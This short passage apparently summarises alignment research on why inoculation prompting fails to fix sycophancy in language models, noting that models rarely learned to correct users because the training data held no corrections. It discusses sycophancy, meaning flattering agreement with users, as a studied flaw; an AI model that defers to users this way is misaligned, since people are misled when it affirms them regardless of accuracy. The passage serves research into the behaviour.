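Sycophancy may be hard to fix with any form of inoculation. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models rarely learned to correct the user, even when inoculation suppressed the flaw. In Wichers and colleagues' sycophancy data, the user's answer was always right, so the data contained no examples of corrections.
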